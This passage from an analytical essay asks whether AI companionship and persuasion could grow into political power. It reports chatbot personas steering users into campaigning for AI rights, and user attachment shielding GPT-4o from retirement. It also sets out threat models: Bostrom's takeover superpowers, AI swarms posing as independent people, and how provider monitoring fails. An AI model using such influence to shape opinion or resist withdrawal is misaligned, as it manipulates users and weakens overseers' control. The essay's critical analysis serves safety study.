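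At the end, the researchers also tested obedience more directly by having the AI suggest unusual uses for a household object. Neither personalised version got people to accept more impossible suggestions. People whose AI had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, about half a suggestion per person, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals win someone's affection before asking for money. It compared an AI with human operators over a week. The 22 participants believed that all their conversation partners were human, and they reported more trust in the AI. When asked to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

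This shows that an AI can win at least as much trust as a person over several days and that people may then do as it asks. It doesn't show that the trust caused them to comply, because nobody received the same request from an AI they had just met. The AI might have been equally successful on the first day. The sample was tiny and came mainly from a university, and the AI and the humans recommended different apps. Participants did not know they were dealing with an AI, so the result may not apply to one that discloses what it is. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

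In *Talk2AI* (2026), participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI over four weeks, and reported after each session how much it had persuaded them. Researchers can use these data to follow how people's views change from week to week, but not to determine whether four conversations persuade more than one, because the trial randomly varied which model people talked to, not how many conversations they had.

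The least tested step in the argument is whether months of friendly contact with an AI that remembers someone persuade that person more than one good conversation with an AI they have never met. No trial described here has compared the two. The longest lasted about a month, and most of those that varied memory or warmth measured attachment and reliance, not whether the AI could change a political opinion or persuade someone to do a large favour.

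Suppose an AI talks with someone once a month, each conversation moves the person's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any change survives each month. The total change would level off at about 17 points just after a conversation (10 divided by 0.6) and fall to about 7 before the next one. Monthly contact would then mostly prevent the effect from fading. In practice, later conversations could be less effective, because the AI would run out of new facts, or more effective, if people came to trust it.

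Researchers could test this by having one group talk for several months with a friendly AI that remembers them, and another group with an AI that doesn't. A third group would meet the AI for the first time at the end. The AI would then make the same argument and request to everyone. If it requested something demanding, such as a large donation or a weekend of campaigning, researchers would learn much more about coalitions than they can from petition signatures. Such a trial would be slow, and hard to justify ethically if it relied on deception. Gressel and colleagues kept theirs to seven days partly because they did not want participants to become attached to a partner who did not exist.

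## Would influence over thousands of people amount to power?

The argument that influence over thousands of people would amount to power has three steps. Relationships give an AI influence over what people believe and do, influence over enough people lets it coordinate them, and coordinated action gives it control over something important, such as a government or a company. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

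### From social skill to control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, gain support and get people to do what it wants. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technology research and making money.

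Bostrom counts an AI as having one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Out-arguing champion debaters by text message falls far short of that. In his scenario, the AI first improves itself, perhaps until it has all six superpowers, and pretends to be friendly while it prepares. Social manipulation helps it, but Bostrom doesn't argue that relationships alone would be enough.

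The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison. An elephant's brain is far bigger than a mouse's, but elephants don't rule mice. Great social skill might not bring great power either, since a very persuasive adviser may still have no soldiers, money or votes.

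In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha, Bostrom and colleagues (2025) describe a more specific route. A malicious swarm is a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and work across several platforms. The agents join online communities and pose as independent people who happen to agree. Real members then change their views to fit what their peers seem to think. The swarm might get people to vote or stay at home, or spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seems acceptable. Schroeder and colleagues present these as possibilities under certain conditions, such as platforms that reward engagement over authenticity.

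Some people join a risky action only after several of their contacts have. If they know an AI is a single party, they count it as one contact, but an AI swarm can pretend to be five. Invented colleagues can't stand on a picket line, though, so this deception works better for changing opinions than for getting people to take risks together.

The best-known human-run influence campaign, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, had little measurable effect. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back its human staff. They are right, but more posts would not have helped much if the same 1% of users had seen them.

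### What 20,000 people could do

If an AI kept in touch with a million people and permanently changed what 2% of them do, it would change the behavior of 20,000 people. The 2% is based on the effect an AI still had on people's opinions five to ten months after one conversation, which averaged about two points on a 100-point scale. The estimate is generous, because someone whose opinion moves that little will usually act as before.

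An extra 20,000 votes could decide a close election. Florida cast a little under 6% of the votes in the 2000 presidential election, so 20,000 extra votes spread evenly across American voters would have included about 1,100 there, twice the winning margin of 537. Few elections are that close, though, and nobody knows in advance which state will decide the result. The 20,000 figure also depends on all million contacts being able to vote and on no other AI persuading them to vote the other way.

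A strike needs people in the same place. If the million contacts are scattered across the economy, at most 20 workers at a firm of 1,000 would walk out. The same 20,000 could do enormous damage if they all worked at a country's ports. An AI that knows where its contacts work could concentrate on the ports, but it would have to win over most of the dockworkers there, and a two-point shift would be far too small for that.

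The number of sympathisers matters even less for a coup, which depends on a few people who command troops. A coup might need ten particular commanders, each deciding independently whether to join.

| Chance that each commander joins | Chance that all ten join |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10% |
| 52% | 0.14% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

A two-point shift leaves the plot almost as unlikely to succeed as before, but if all ten commanders are nearly certain to join, it has a better than even chance. Real commanders watch one another, so believing that the others will join could make all ten more likely to join. An AI that advised all of them could spread that belief, but its power would come from whom it talks to and how much they trust it, and its other 999,990 contacts would add very little.

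### A few key supporters

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in The Logic of Political Survival (2003), explains why a few people can matter so much. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, that coalition is enough voters to win an election, while in an autocracy it may be a few senior officers and business owners.

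Leaders keep these supporters loyal with rewards. Let R be the revenue a leader controls, S the size of the selectorate and W the size of the winning coalition. A challenger could promise to share everything, which would give each member of a new coalition R/W. But a current supporter can't be sure of a place in that coalition, and in the simplest version of the theory their chance is W/S. The challenger's offer is therefore worth:

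(R/W) × (W/S) = R/S

The leader has to pay each supporter slightly more than this, which costs about RW/S in total. With revenue of $1 billion and a selectorate of 100,000, each supporter costs about $10,000. A coalition of 1,000 costs $10 million, and the leader keeps 99% of the revenue. A coalition of 50,000 costs $500 million. When leaders need that many supporters, they do better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools.

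On this theory, a million shallow relationships are most useful in a democracy, where the winning coalition is large. They are much less useful where a ruler depends on a thousand officials, and close ties to ten generals could give an AI more power there than a million friendly users. Many of those users may also have no say in who governs the country.

An AI that reaches many people may also reach important ones. In a country of 100 million, a random million would include about ten of the 1,000 most essential supporters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an August 2025 post (reproduced in Kellogg 2025) that he could imagine many people trusting ChatGPT's advice on their most important decisions, and that this made him uneasy. If a few of those people run ministries or armies, their conversations could matter more than all the others. But they also have the most reason to check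 the advice, and the staff to do it.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks criticises the theory for assuming that members of a small coalition lose their positions if the ruler falls. Many have power of their own, based on seniority or competence. If she is right, rulers have less control over such people than the formula suggests, and an AI that offered them only advice and company would probably have even less.

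### A million people with one contact in common

Most of an AI's users don't know one another, so it is hard to call them a coalition. Friends who take a risk together can vouch for each other and shame anyone who backs out, but users tied only to the AI can't. The AI could tell them what others had promised, but they would have to take its word. Someone who backed out would lose only the AI's good opinion or, if the company that runs the AI agreed, access to it.

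The same isolation makes it harder for users to unite against the AI, as it did for the Medici's supporters. But users of the same chatbot can find one another by searching for a hashtag.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o did exactly that. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon brought it back, within a day according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*

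*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights, though the data show only that the two tended to appear in the same posts.

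On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. This time users were better organised. The #keep4o movement (2026) described itself in a press release as a global coalition of users and developers. The petition to save the model reached 21,900 signatures, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Other users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

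The campaign got a lot of attention for its size. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. They had about 58 million views in total and came from 6,270 accounts, or almost ten posts each. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That would be 100,000 people for every 100 million users, so even most of the model's regular users probably did not sign the petition.

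These users did win another six months with the model, and OpenAI said their feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The first protest probably worked because OpenAI had little to lose by giving in to paying customers who had received no warning. By February, the company had warmer replacements and few people still used the old model. The protesters had no way to force the company to keep it.

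### Did GPT-4o direct any of it?

There is some evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the campaign, but none that it led the campaign. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote in August 2025 that many of the private messages asking for the model's return were "clearly written by 4o". According to the posts Kellogg copied, another user replied that the scary thing was that 4o hadn't written them. Even if roon was right, people who use a chatbot to write their emails would naturally use it to write a complaint.

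Lopez's September 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbots coming closer to directing people. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personas then steered many of these users into posting manifestos, setting up forums, campaigning for AI rights and sharing prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some of this took a lot of effort, and many of the users had shown no earlier interest in anything like it.

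This is the best evidence that an AI can get people to work for a cause they didn't already support. But Lopez searched for such cases and gives no estimate of how common they are. The personas' similar behaviour doesn't show that they were coordinating, because copies of one model tend to respond to similar users in similar ways. GPT-4o was also known for agreeing with people too readily, and a model like that will help a user who wants to save it for the same reason it would help with any other plan. The campaign also did not depend on the model's help. In May 2026, three months after ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o, fans marked the second anniversary of its release with a video on a Times Square billboard, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but some users still refuse to let it die*.

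Users' attachment to a model can protect it even if the model never planned for that. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, and that this is a safety problem in itself. If companies keep the models that users fight for and make later ones more like them, models that inspire attachment will tend to last longer than others, whatever their aims.

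Protecting a model is still very different from obeying it. The protesters were acting for their own sake, to keep something they valued. Among the posts in Wu's data that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. In selectorate theory's terms, GPT-4o gave them a reward that no challenger could match, which is a good basis for loyalty. But a leader has command only if people will also follow instructions unrelated to keeping that leader, such as voting for a candidate they dislike, and the campaign never tested whether the protesters would do that for GPT-4o.

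### Who holds the relationships?

OpenAI could end every user's relationship with GPT-4o in a day because the company, not the model, controlled the service. It could also change those relationships without ending them. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to a different model partway through a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The company could therefore replace the model in the conversations most likely to create a bond.

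Providers of companion apps have the same control. Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions in 2023, and Lai cites a study in which users grieved the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service. This suggests that a relationship can sometimes continue without its original provider, but the user has to move it, and many didn't think that was possible.

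A provider can also sell the relationships. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including users' chats. On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the plan. They said the data came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). An earlier $10 million agreement had put no privacy limits on the eventual buyer (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026).

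In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of its brand, apps, AI models and other assets, with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash and that the sale still faces a court hearing in December.

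The bid comes to less than $2 per US account, even if all of the money is for the accounts and none is for the brand or the models. At that price, 10,000 existing relationships would cost under $20,000, far less than building them. The low price partly reflects the lawsuits against the company, and many of the accounts may be inactive. Still, the price suggests that bidders did not expect these relationships to bring in much money, let alone power. The buyer also can't be sure that users will trust the characters as much once they know who owns them.

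### Rivals, detection and the provider's backing

An AI that sought power against its provider's wishes would also face opposition from rival AIs. Most chatbot users have tried several chatbots, so they could ask another one whether the advice they were getting was sound. Two similarly persuasive AIs arguing for opposite candidates would largely cancel each other out, but only if they talked with the same people or reached about the same number of voters.

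Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor traffic for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be independent. They also suggest stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, and an international network of researchers, an "AI Influence Observatory", to publish evidence of manipulation. They expect attackers to adapt by copying the patterns of real grassroots campaigns, so the aim is to make manipulation harder and more expensive. Requiring proof of identity can also harm dissidents and whistleblowers, who often need to stay anonymous.

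These defences suit public posts, where a platform can compare thousands of accounts. They would do much less against an assistant that nudged each user in private, because each user would see only their own conversation and only the provider could compare them all. Monitoring by the provider is therefore the main safeguard against this kind of influence.

That safeguard disappears if the provider backs the AI. The provider would not withdraw, retrain or report the model, and could give every instance the same political aim and access to users' histories. It might build the necessary skills for commercial reasons anyway. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that persuasion is a natural and profitable use of AI that developers can easily train for. Politicians might not intervene either. Schroeder and colleagues note that many of them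 spread misleading material themselves and may not want to restrict a tool that helps their campaigns.

Most of the obstacles in this section apply to an AI working alone and not to a company that uses one, although the company's users could still leave, its employees could tell the press, and courts and regulators could act once they knew. Any power the company gained through the AI would belong mainly to whoever writes the AI's instructions. The AI would have power of its own only if the people in charge could no longer overrule it, or relied on its advice so much that they no longer tried.
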